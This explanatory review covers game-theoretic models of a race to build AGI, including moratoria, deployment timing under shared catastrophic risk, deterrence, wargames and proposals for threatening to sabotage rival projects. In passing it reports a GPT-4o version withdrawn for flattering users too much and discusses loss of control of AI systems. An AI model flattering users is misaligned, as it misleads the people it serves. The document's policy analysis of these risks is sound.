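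Roussel and colleagues also claim that governments increasingly see loss of control as costly, which would make a moratorium more likely. Their evidence includes open letters, opinion polls, the creation of AI safety institutes and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. This evidence is weak, partly because President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The model also depends on the cost of a catastrophe relative to the prize, and governments may have come to value the prize more highly too. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

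### Is the race a Prisoner's Dilemma?

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026), an essay by a philosophy teacher, treats caution as building nothing. If both sides pause, each gets a payoff of 0. A side that builds alone loses control of its AI with probability *q* and otherwise wins. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and the first to finish has the same probability *q* of losing control.

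Building alone is worse than pausing if *q* times the harm of a disaster exceeds (1 − *q*) times the value of winning. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game becomes a stag hunt once *q* is above 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, once *q* is above 1%. The essay replies to a claim by the commentator Hunter Ash that deterrence would fail unless the probability of doom were well above 50%. In this model, a threshold of 50% is right only if a disaster is no worse than winning is good.

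The essay also points out that the threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race. But the worse losing would be, the more a side must trust its rival before it should pause. Suppose winning is worth 10, losing −10 and disaster −90, and *q* is 20%. A side should then pause if it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to do the same. If losing is worth −30 instead, the required likelihood rises to about 62%.

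An argument that the essay quotes from Leopold Aschenbrenner therefore still has some force. He wrote in 2024 that arms control would be very unstable in a close race, because a side could too easily break out and reach superintelligence first. In the repeated RAND model, this is a case in which AGI is likely to arrive before the other side can respond. The essay accepts that verification and assurance are the hard part.

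In this model, as in the one by Abraham and colleagues, caution almost never dominates. If the rival is going to build anyway, the chance of disaster is the same whether or not the other side builds too. The author notes that this would change if the loser's AI could also cause a disaster.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives another reason to think that joining a race adds to the danger. Racing leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability, and competition draws people and computing work away from that research. A small effect of this kind could make caution the dominant strategy. If *K* is 5 when one side accelerates but 7 when both do, mutual acceleration brings each side −1, while remaining cautious against an accelerating rival still brings −0.4.

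So whether the race is a Prisoner's Dilemma depends on the expected harm and on what the sides would give up by being cautious. Calling it a Prisoner's Dilemma without estimating either assumes the answer. The essay's title is also too strong, since its own model gives a Prisoner's Dilemma when *q* is low enough.

### Unequal rivals, many firms and different beliefs

In all the two-choice models, caution becomes more attractive as the expected harm grows relative to the prize. This still holds when the rivals are unequal or numerous, but the thresholds can change a lot.

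Suppose that, in the model by Roussel and colleagues, one state would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. Mutual pausing is then an equilibrium only if *C* is above about 3.6, compared with 1.6 for equal states, because the weaker state has more to gain by racing. But above 3.6 it is the only equilibrium, whereas equal states need a *C* above 8.9 for that. The stronger state would pause whatever its rival did, so the weaker one needs no reassurance, and a mutual pause is easier to coordinate than it is between equals. When *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the stronger state pauses and the weaker one races.

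Other work suggests that the laggard matters most. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*'s model, a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile doesn't use a risky technology until it has caught up. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which the leader shares other discoveries with a laggard that agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. When the prize is large, such a pact can prevent a race only for some sizes of the gap between the two sides.

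*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also reports experimental evidence for the effect in its title. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a similar game, in which two companies race for at least five rounds. A safe step moves a company forward by 1 and costs it money, while an unsafe step moves it forward by 1.5 but makes a setback more likely. The company in the lead at the end wins the prize. Language models playing this game followed more extreme policies than people did. But a setback harms only the company that took the risk, so the game doesn't show how players would treat a disaster that harmed everyone.

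More firms make caution harder to sustain. Suppose *n* firms compete in the example, and an accelerating firm is four times as likely to win as a cautious one. The two values of *K* at which the game changes become 6 − 6/*n* and 24 − 24/*n*. For two firms these are 3 and 12, as before, but for five they are 4.8 and 19.2. If *K* is 4, two firms can both remain cautious, but with five, each would gain by accelerating alone. If *K* is 15, caution dominates for two firms but not for three. To sustain caution, firms must also be able to see what their rivals are doing. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), when the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If the firms can't monitor one another well, this becomes a war of attrition.

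Mutual caution is most fragile when the sides disagree about *K*. Abraham and colleagues assume that both sides see the same danger, as do Roussel and colleagues. Rendall and colleagues doubt this, arguing that even developers who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. They add that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind a rival.

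Mutual caution is an equilibrium only if both sides think *K* is above 3. Suppose one side thinks *K* is 2, the other thinks it is 5, and each knows what the other thinks. The first side accelerates whatever the other does, so the second accelerates too, although it would have preferred mutual caution. If the second side thinks *K* is 15, it stays cautious, and the first side wins four times in five.

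With many firms, the lowest estimate of the danger matters most. If each firm independently has a 10% chance of thinking the danger is too small to justify caution, the chance that at least one thinks so is 19% for two firms and 65% for ten. New evidence of danger is therefore unlikely to stop a race unless it convinces the least worried competitor.

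## When to deploy: a race in which both sides share the catastrophe

In the models so far, each side chose how carefully to build its AI. A side that has nearly finished also has to choose when to deploy it. Another year of testing would make the system safer, but a rival might deploy its own during that year. Economists call this a preemption game, a contest in which waiting improves the prize but whoever acts first takes most of it. Preempting a rival here means adopting or deploying a technology first, not attacking first.

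### Why rivals move too early

The standard model comes from Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*. Two firms can each adopt a new technology once, and each sees when the other does so. Adoption gets cheaper over time, which is a reason to wait, but the first firm has the new technology to itself until the second follows. Suppose the payoffs depend as follows on when the first firm adopts:

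| Year of first adoption | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's payoff | 0 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Follower's payoff | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A firm that was sure of going first would wait until year 5 and get a payoff of 8. But its rival would rather adopt in year 4 and get 7 than follow and get 3. Knowing this, the first firm would adopt in year 3, and so on back to year 2, when leading and following are both worth 3. Moving early therefore leaves the leader with 3 instead of the 8 it would have got by waiting.

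The race depends on firms being able to change their plans. Steg (2015) notes in *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* that it doesn't arise in an earlier model by Jennifer Reinganum, in which firms commit to adoption dates in advance. If one firm is bound to adopt in year 5, a rival that adopts in year 4 leads for only a year, because the first firm can't respond by delaying.

Fudenberg and Tirole also found that firms can avoid the race if the gain from preempting is small enough. Suppose adopting together in year 8 is worth 9 to each firm, and leading is never worth more than 8. If each firm expects the other to wait until then, neither gains by adopting earlier.

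Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2008), in *Preemption Games*, tested the basic prediction with 72 people. Each player watched the value of an investment rise and fall, and could lose the opportunity at any moment. Players knew their own cost of investing, between 50 and 80. In some rounds they played alone, and in others three players competed and the first to invest took everything. In theory, a lone player with a cost of 60 should wait for a value of 90 or 108, depending on how the value moves, but the same player with two rivals should wait for no more than about 67. The players did invest at much lower values when they had rivals.

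Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, found a similar pattern among scientists who determine protein structures. The most promising structures attracted more competition, and scientists finished them faster but less accurately. The effect was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first, which suggests that competition was the cause.

### How the disaster drops out of the calculation

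Other scientists can correct a poor protein structure. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the finance researcher David Tan (2026) asks what happens when a mistake is a catastrophe for everyone. He released the paper in December 2025 and revised it in May 2026.

In Tan's model, two sides can each deploy AGI. Suppose that deployment succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise causes a disaster in which each side loses 100. Deploying also costs 1. If deployment succeeds, the side that deployed gets the AGI's full value, *V*, and the other side gets nothing.

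An actor with no rival gets 0.9*V* − 10 − 1 on average by deploying and 0 by holding back. It therefore deploys only if *V* is above about 12.2.

Now suppose a rival is certain to deploy if the actor doesn't. Leading is still worth 0.9*V* − 11, but following is worth −10, because the rival's system brings the same 10% chance of disaster. The expected loss of 10 from disaster cancels out of the comparison, so the actor deploys if 0.9*V* is more than 1, which means *V* above about 1.1.

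If *V* is 5, for example, leading is worth −6.5 and following is worth −10. Each side would deploy at an expected loss to avoid a larger one. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", and it widens as the disaster gets worse:

| Cost of disaster to each side | Racer deploys if *V* is above | Lone actor deploys if *V* is above | Best threshold for both sides together |
|---|---|---|---|
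| 10 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 12.2 | 23.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 112.2 | 223.3 |

The last column counts the harm to both sides. Even a lone actor would deploy too early by this standard, because such an actor ignores the other side's losses.

A worse disaster leaves a racer's threshold for deploying unchanged, so more of the deployments that would happen anyway are expected to do harm.

### Is the rival certain to deploy?

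Tan's comparison leaves out the possibility that neither side deploys, which would be worth 0 to each. If *V* is 5, each side would prefer that to any outcome except winning safely.

Suppose a side thinks its rival will deploy with probability *q* if it waits. Waiting is then worth −10*q* when the disaster costs 100. The disaster no longer cancels out completely, and the threshold for deploying depends on *q*:

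| Chance that the rival deploys | Threshold if disaster costs 100 | Threshold if disaster costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 12.2 |
| 50% | 6.7 | 56.7 |
| 0% | 12.2 | 112.2 |

A worse disaster deters deployment unless the rival is certain to deploy. Even a 10% chance that the rival will hold back makes a large difference to the decision when the disaster is bad enough.

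If each side expects the other to hold back, holding back is an equilibrium throughout the loss-making range, much like joint late adoption in Fudenberg and Tirole's model. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the race to superintelligence a "trust dilemma" for a similar reason. They argue that if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and states care most about survival, the race is so dangerous that both sides should prefer to cooperate.

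Tan knows that some models allow for mutual restraint, including the one by Abraham and colleagues. He says they study the choice before a race begins, whereas he studies a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will accelerate. This is a reason to think that *q* is high, but not that it is 100%. In 2026, for instance, AI companies paused some training and cancelled a planned release.

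The assumption is more plausible when there are many rivals, since only one of them has to deploy. If the disaster means a loss of 100, a side facing one rival with a 20% chance of deploying has a threshold of 10. With nine such rivals acting independently, the threshold falls to 2.6.

### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

In the Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* (2026), Tan argues that the logic of nuclear deterrence does not hold in an AI race. A nuclear power that refrains from attacking survives, so its payoff from waiting is about 0. The worse a nuclear war would be, the more a state would need to gain from striking first to justify it. But a side that refrains from deploying AGI still suffers if its rival's system fails. Tan concludes that states will race even if catastrophe is likely, because they see certain defeat as worse.

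Much of this contrast comes from assuming that the nuclear rival will hold back and the AI rival will not. A nuclear power that expects an attack can't count on surviving if it waits, either. If striking first would reduce the damage it suffers, it may attack out of fear. For this reason, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* treats a nuclear standoff as a stag hunt too.

A state with a secure second-strike capability can punish an attack, which gives it a reason to expect its rival to wait. But a side that holds back its AI has no similar deterrent. Unless it can threaten some other punishment, it has to rely on the rival being afraid to deploy its own AI, and the rival may think that AI is safe.

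### When the risks are not the same

The disaster also stays in the calculation if one side's system is safer than the other's. Suppose a side puts the risk from its own system at 10% and the risk from its rival's at 20%. Following is now worth −20. Leading would be worth −11 even if success were worth nothing, so the side would still deploy.

Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium". It equals the harm from the disaster multiplied by the difference between the two risks, so the people who fear a disaster most have the strongest reason to hurry. He thinks the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have justified their work in roughly this way. Both sides in a race can believe they are the safer one, although at least one must be wrong.

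The same reasoning can favour caution. If a side puts the risk from its rival's system at only 5%, following is worth −5 and the threshold for deploying rises from 1.1 to 6.7. The result is the same if both systems are equally risky but a disaster would do half as much harm to the side that didn't cause it.

Waiting can also make the rival's system safer. In Tan's model, the chance of success rises with time spent on safety research, but he compares leading and following as though the rival would deploy at the same moment. If ten years of research have reduced the risk to 10%, his formula implies that another year would reduce it to about 7.9%. If the rival would spend that year on safety research and then deploy, following is worth −7.9, which raises the threshold to 3.4. If a disaster means a loss of 1,000, the threshold is about 24.

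So the cancellation is exact only if the rival is sure to deploy, with the same risk and the same harm to both sides. These conditions come closest to holding at the end of a race, when two similar projects are ready and each expects the other to deploy within days.

### Would a small disaster slow the race?

Tan doubts that a limited AI disaster would frighten governments into cooperating, as some people hope. A disaster might raise each side's estimate of how bad a catastrophe would be, but in his model that estimate doesn't affect the decision to deploy. If each side thinks its own system is safer, the disaster could even speed up the race by increasing the saviour premium. He says the race between the United States and China accelerated in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning about extinction. That fits his model, but the governments may simply not have believed the warnings.

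A disaster could also change what each side expects the other to do. Suppose both sides then doubled their estimate of the harm from a catastrophe, from 100 to 200, and saw an even chance that the other would hold back. The threshold would rise from 1.1 to 12.2. The disaster would have no effect if each side still thought the other was certain to deploy. A public accident that both governments investigate together might therefore slow a race more than a worse accident that each learns about in secret.

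### Making the deployer pay

Tan proposes two ways to change the incentives. One is to make whoever deploys an unsafe system pay a penalty that the other side doesn't. The penalty appears only in the payoff from leading, so it doesn't cancel out. A penalty of 100 after a disaster raises the racer's threshold from 1.1 to 12.2, and a penalty of 200 raises it to 23.3, the best threshold for both sides together. Tan calls the penalty of 200 the "double liability rule" because it is twice each side's loss from the disaster.

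Nobody could collect the penalty if the disaster killed everyone, so Tan suggests that developers hand over the money beforehand, through an escrow account or a catastrophe bond. They would forfeit it if they deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster followed.

The size of the penalty needed depends on when the deployer pays it. The double liability rule assumes that the deployer pays only if there is a disaster, which happens one time in ten. If it instead loses the money every time it deploys without a certificate, a penalty of 20 has the same effect as one of 200 under the rule. The smaller sum is easier to raise, though raising it might still be impossible when the possible harm is the ruin of the world. Tan accepts that no company or state could post the full amount under his rule, but argues that a smaller penalty would still help.

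A government could impose such a rule on domestic companies if inspectors could tell whether a system was safe. It is much harder to see who could impose it on the United States and China. If only one of them were liable, that side might wait while the other deployed. Tan also recognises that a developer might willingly forfeit the money to gain total dominance.

### Sharing the prize

His other remedy is to guarantee the loser a share of the winner's gains. He cites the windfall clause, a proposal under which AI developers would agree in advance to share extremely large profits. Sharing doesn't bring the disaster back into the comparison if the rival is certain to deploy. It works by reducing the advantage of leading until it no longer covers the cost of deployment:

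| Follower's share of the prize | Racer deploys if *V* is above |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1 |
| 25% | 2.2 |
| 40% | 5.6 |
| 47.6% | 23.3 |

Giving the follower a modest share of the prize therefore does little to raise the threshold. With these numbers, the follower needs almost half the prize before the threshold reaches the level that is best for both sides. With exactly half, neither side would ever want to deploy first, because only the leader pays for deployment. Tan thinks some excess caution is acceptable, because the losses from a catastrophe may be unlimited, unlike those from delay.

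Sharing might also reduce a problem that monitoring creates. If each side can confirm that the other is years from finishing, both can safely wait. But a side that learns its rival is about to deploy may rush out an unfinished system to avoid losing everything. Tan argues that a guaranteed share would weaken this motive.

A promise to share is hard to believe because the winner would have to keep it after winning. Tan assumes that the first side to deploy a working AGI will dominate the other in every field, and a side that powerful could refuse to share. This is an extreme form of the rising state's commitment problem. An agreement would be easier to believe if the sharing began before either side had won, for example through joint ownership of the system, while each could still punish the other for breaking its word.

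## Would being first with advanced AI be decisive, and could fear of it start a war?

Tan's assumption of total dominance is extreme, but the results of the other race models also depend on the size of the prize they assume. If being first to advanced AI brought only a few profitable years, states would have little reason to take large risks for it, and even less to start a war. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, observes that there has been comparatively little rigorous research on how AGI would affect competition between the United States and China.

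### How a lead could become dominance

A lead in AI research could compound. AI systems already do some of the engineering for their successors. If they came to do most of it, the leading project might improve faster and faster, which researchers call an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

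If research moved at ten times the usual pace, a rival six months behind would lack what used to be five years of progress. But factories, procurement and training might not speed up as much as research. If AI made weapons design ten times faster but only doubled the speed of production, the same six-month lead would amount to one year of ordinary progress in the weapons armies actually had. The rival would reach the leader's present level six months later. To gain lasting dominance, the leader would have to use those months to do something the rival couldn't reverse, such as disarming it.

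*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection of essays, covers several ways this might happen. In one of the essays, the RAND researcher Karl Mueller lists four capabilities that enthusiasts expect AGI to bring:

- military and cyber weapons that other states can't resist
- defences that protect the owner even from a large nuclear attack
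- explosive economic growth
- tools for manipulating a rival's political system

Economic growth would work most slowly. If two economies began at the same size, and one grew 20% a year while the other grew 3%, the first would be about 4.6 times as large after ten years. A lead that large would once have made a country far stronger in war. But the American economy is already hundreds of times larger than North Korea's, and the United States has been unable to make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons.

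### Fearon's case that nuclear deterrence would survive

James Fearon argues in his chapter of the collection that AGI, which he defines broadly enough to include superintelligence, would not let a state conquer a nuclear-armed rival. He says nuclear weapons matter so much because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. He uses the example of North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population but is quite secure against invasion because of its nuclear weapons.

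Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A government fighting for its survival will accept a high risk, however advanced its enemy's drones are.

To escape this, the leader in AI would have to destroy nearly all of its rival's nuclear forces in a first strike, or stop nearly all of the surviving weapons from reaching their targets. Suppose the rival has 10 submarines and 100 mobile missile launchers, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The attacker then has about a one-in-three chance of destroying all 110. Even if the chance for each is 99.9%, there is about a one-in-ten chance that at least one survives, and a single submarine can carry enough warheads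 to destroy several cities.

The attacker also couldn't be sure of those percentages. Nobody can rehearse a surprise attack on another country's entire nuclear force, whereas operators of a complex system such as air traffic control can learn from its everyday failures. Fearon doubts that AGI could reliably estimate the odds of success when thousands of untested steps all have to work. He also cites Edward Geist, a RAND researcher who argues that combining the readings from all the necessary sensors may be beyond any computer.

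The rival can make the problem harder even without AGI. It can build decoys, choose routes at random, cut its command systems off from outside networks and use codes printed on paper. If American sensors could find submarines anywhere in the oceans, Russia could move missile submarines to Lake Baikal. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't be enough, because a state could smuggle small nuclear bombs into its rival's cities, much as criminals smuggle drugs. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo that missile defences can't stop, apparently in part as a response to American work on those defences.

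A cyberattack might disable the rival's command system without destroying any weapons. Fearon expects the effect to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered.

He concludes that fear of China reaching AGI first doesn't justify a dangerous arms race or a preventive attack. He is more worried that AGI would help individuals and small groups make biological or chemical weapons, or spread propaganda that destroys trust within a society.

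### How far his argument holds

One reply is that people can't predict what a superintelligence could do. Rendall and colleagues compare people speculating about whether it could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. They add that a threat isn't necessarily improbable because it is hard to conceive of. Viruses, for example, were hard to conceive of before modern medicine.

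Fearon anticipates part of this, arguing that if AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow, such as controlling the minds of generals, no defence would be worth planning. Racing for AGI would also make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power. This is a good answer to people who cite unlimited powers as a reason to race, but it doesn't show that such powers are impossible.

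Timing is a more concrete difficulty. Fearon accepts that a state's countermeasures would depend on how quickly its government and armed forces reacted. A new submarine takes years to build, so an advance in tracking submarines might leave a rival exposed for some time. The attacker would usually need new equipment too, but much less for a cyberattack. The most dangerous lead might therefore be one that let a state paralyse its rival's command system for a few hours and attack with missiles it already had.

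Some of the countermeasures are themselves dangerous. Fearon notes that a state worried about interference could program its missiles before launch and have no further contact with them, but then it couldn't call them back. A bomb hidden in a foreign city might preserve deterrence, but someone could find it or set it off by accident.

His claim is also limited to conquering a nuclear power or coercing it over its vital interests. AGI might still help a state defeat a country without nuclear weapons, or seize territory that a nuclear power cared less about. For example, China might use better targeting to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. Being first could therefore be very valuable without bringing control over every rival. Fearon guesses, however, that AGI would generally help defenders more, because attackers have to cross open ground.

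### How long a lead might last

The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union, helped by espionage, tested its own in August 1949. The four-year monopoly did not give the United States control over the Soviet Union.

Leads in AI models can be much shorter. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well as o1 on many mathematics and coding tests. DeepSeek also published the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, so others could run it. This is only one case, and it involved matching a public model. A company could have a longer lead if it kept its best model secret.

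Theft could shorten a lead further. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, notes in his chapter of the RAND collection that hackers reportedly broke into OpenAI in 2023. He also cites RAND security experts who judged in 2024 that the leading AI companies were years away from reliably stopping sophisticated state attackers. A government that stole a model's weights would avoid the cost of training the model.

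A state that stole the leader's model would still need chips to run it. If the leader had a million advanced chips and the thief had 100,000, the leader could run ten times as many copies of the same model and put them to work on research. Brundage expects computing power to be the main limit on states that are behind. A lead in chips may therefore last longer than a lead in models, especially if AI systems do most of the research.

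That advantage can also shrink. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China but later allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chip there under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

This evidence makes it unlikely that a company could dominate the world merely by releasing the best model a few months early. It is less relevant to an intelligence explosion, which could widen the gap faster than rivals could copy or steal the results. Nobody has yet observed one from start to finish, so ordinary product releases may be a poor guide to how one would unfold.

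### Is speed or uncertainty more dangerous?

The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger comes before AGI arrives, while governments are unsure what their rivals can do. In her chapter of the RAND collection, she compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union faced crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She argues that faster and more open progress could be safer, because prolonged uncertainty creates more chances for a fatal mistake.

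Kreps also thinks AGI could make crises less dangerous. Governments could use it to simulate how a rival would react to a blockade or economic sanctions. If rivals used similar methods and assumptions, their forecasts might converge, and each would be less likely to misread the other.

Brundage thinks the speed of change is itself dangerous. He notes that the nuclear powers took many years to develop the ideas, hold the talks and build the safeguards that made the Cold War somewhat stable, whereas AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. A state might then start a preventive war (he calls it preemptive) because it feared that a rival would soon neutralise its nuclear deterrent. He also warns of a "flash war", in which automated weapons respond to each other too quickly for people to intervene. The name comes from the flash crash of 2010, when American share prices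 plunged and recovered within minutes.

He gives evidence that competition already makes companies hurry. By 2025, outside experts often had only days or weeks to test a new model, while two years earlier companies had sometimes delayed releases for many months. Better procedures explain part of the change, but companies were also releasing models with faults that testing could easily have found. For example, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. This is good evidence that speed leads to carelessness, but it only indirectly supports the claim that speed leads to war.

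A simple calculation illustrates the disagreement between Kreps and Brundage. Suppose the uncertain period would last twenty years, with a 2% risk of war each year. The total risk is about 33%. Shortening the period to five years reduces it to about 10% if the yearly risk stays the same. But if haste raises the yearly risk to 8%, the total is about 34%, no lower than before. Kreps is right only if the yearly risk rises by a smaller factor than the period shrinks.

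Their timescales also differ. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. Brundage predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Even if progress were twice as fast as Kreps expects, AGI would arrive much later than Brundage expects it to without any extra effort to speed it up.

Much of Kreps's case rests on the assumption that governments can observe roughly how large their rivals' projects are and how well their rivals' models perform. But she recognises that AI is easy to hide and that a state could fall behind if it was open while its rival was secretive. A race may make governments less willing to share information when they need it most.

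Better information could prevent a war that begins because each side misjudges the other's resolve, but it couldn't make a rising state's promises binding. A clear forecast that a rival would soon be dominant might even make an attack more tempting. But Fearon doubts that AGI could forecast such crises well. There are too few wars between major powers to test its predictions, so governments would find it hard to tell good forecasts from misleading ones.

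### Would fear of losing be enough for war?

Fearon's reasons for calm can restrain only leaders who accept them. As Mueller points out, governments act on their beliefs about AGI, even when those beliefs are wrong. But a leader who expects a rival's AI to be decisive must still consider what an attack would achieve and what losses it might bring.

Suppose a government would lose 100 if its rival came to dominate it and 400 in a nuclear war. It can attack the rival's AI project, but the attack might fail to stop the project or might lead to nuclear war. The table gives the lowest probability of the rival's AI being decisive at which attacking is worthwhile:

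| Chance that the attack leads to nuclear war | Attack stops the project half the time | Attack stops the project one time in five |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16% | 37% |
| 5% | 38% | 83% |
| 10% | 73% | Never worthwhile |
| 15% | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile |

Rendall and colleagues' reasons for doubting that a preventive war would happen fit this calculation. Policymakers have never seen a superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction, so they would think it unlikely to be decisive. Cyberattacks or strikes on data centres might not stop the project. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and either would find it hard to justify risking nuclear war to stop a rival's seemingly harmless research.

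They do not rule it out, though. The United States accepted some risk of nuclear war to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba. If a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion, leaders might stop treating superintelligence as fiction. In the table's terms, a government might suddenly raise its estimate of the probability of a decisive advantage from 10% to 80%. It would then attack even if it saw a 10% chance of nuclear war, provided it thought the attack had an even chance of success.

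War could also begin over Taiwan, which China claims and which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. This could happen even if neither side believed in superintelligence. Leaders who feared a disarming strike, even without good reason, might also be quicker to use force in a crisis.

AI could make it harder to judge who would win a war. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its forces, so both sides might expect victory. Fearon thinks the same danger could make leaders more cautious, because neither side could be confident that its own weapons would work. Hidden cyberattacks are therefore most likely to cause a war when leaders don't suspect them.

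### Is China trying to win this race?

This matters less if only one side is racing for superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues say that, at least in public, China does not appear to be trying to build it first. They also see less secrecy and weaker controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race. They think the decision to allow H200 sales suggests that the United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either.

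Rendall and colleagues cite the AI researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and organisations linked to the United States have almost entirely created and promoted the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which can use the threat of China to argue against regulation. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Rendall and colleagues compare this to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat, though they think some people promoting the story probably believe it.

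A claim can be true even if a company profits from it. China's public behaviour is useful evidence, but a government with a secret project would avoid talking about it. China could also want the benefits of AGI without trying to be first. Mueller suggests that it might let American companies do the expensive pioneering work, copy or steal the results, and try to put them to use faster than the United States does. China would then have a strong motive to spy on American laboratories and little reason to destroy them.

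American fears of a Chinese project to build AGI could still lead China to start one. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Chinese leaders might respond with their own project if they came to believe that the United States was seeking permanent dominance. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* similarly argues that American efforts to hold back Chinese AI companies could provoke a conflict and ruin the chances of a global agreement on AI safety.

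### What people do in simulated crises

Exercises with human players offer some evidence of how officials might respond to such fears. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of Two Moonshots, a scenario in RAND's Day After AGI exercises. A simulated national security adviser led the discussion, and participants had to recommend a course of action to the American president.

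The participants first learned from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within twelve months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company said it had passed a threshold it regarded as AGI and asked for direct government support. The participants had to decide how far to believe these claims, and wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly.

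The participants' advice depended heavily on what they thought being first would bring. Those who expected a large advantage from acquiring AGI first favoured a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about dangers to humanity wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

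This supports the idea that people are more willing to take risks when they believe the prize is decisive. But the participants were told that China had started a crash programme, so we can't tell whether they would have inferred one from real, ambiguous intelligence. They also advised only the American side, and the organisers had decided China's first move in advance. In a real crisis, an aggressive American response might change what China did next.

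Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) used a similar design for another scenario in the series, Robot Insurgency. In each of its four runs, the players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, a group of the president's most senior security officials. With so few runs, neither exercise can show how often real officials would choose a particular response.

Other games give China a team of its own or let the players' choices change the course of events. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session of one such game, Intelligence Rising, held in Paris with twelve former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The session shows how a measure meant to slow a rival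 could lead to a military crisis, but the link between the two was the moderator's judgement.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose a policy that officials could adopt without first settling how much being first matters. They advise the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare defences against new AI-enabled weapons, without aiming to win the race or slow it down. If being first matters little, the country would have avoided a dangerous contest. If it matters a great deal, the preparations might give the United States time to respond before a rival could use its lead.

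## Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project

If fear of a rival's AI could lead a government to attack, the threat of an attack might also persuade the rival to hold back. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that states can deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that comes too close. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

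In 2023, before MAIM was proposed, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium on frontier AI whose members would be willing to bomb a data centre that broke it. His threat would enforce an agreement, whereas even the most basic form of MAIM is meant to work without one.

### How MAIM is meant to work

Suppose an American project is close to superintelligence. The Americans may lose control of the system, which may harm China along with everyone else, or they may keep control and use it to dominate China. Chinese leaders therefore have a reason to disrupt the project before it succeeds, and American leaders have the same reason to disrupt a Chinese one. If each government expects the other to disrupt its project, it has less to gain by trying to build superintelligence.

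The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours stopping the development of superintelligence, describes a ladder of possible responses in *Refining MAIM* (2025). A state would start with covert sabotage and could move on to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on AI facilities, and finally wider hostilities that threaten other assets. Starting low gives the target a chance to back down and lets the threatening state show that it is serious.

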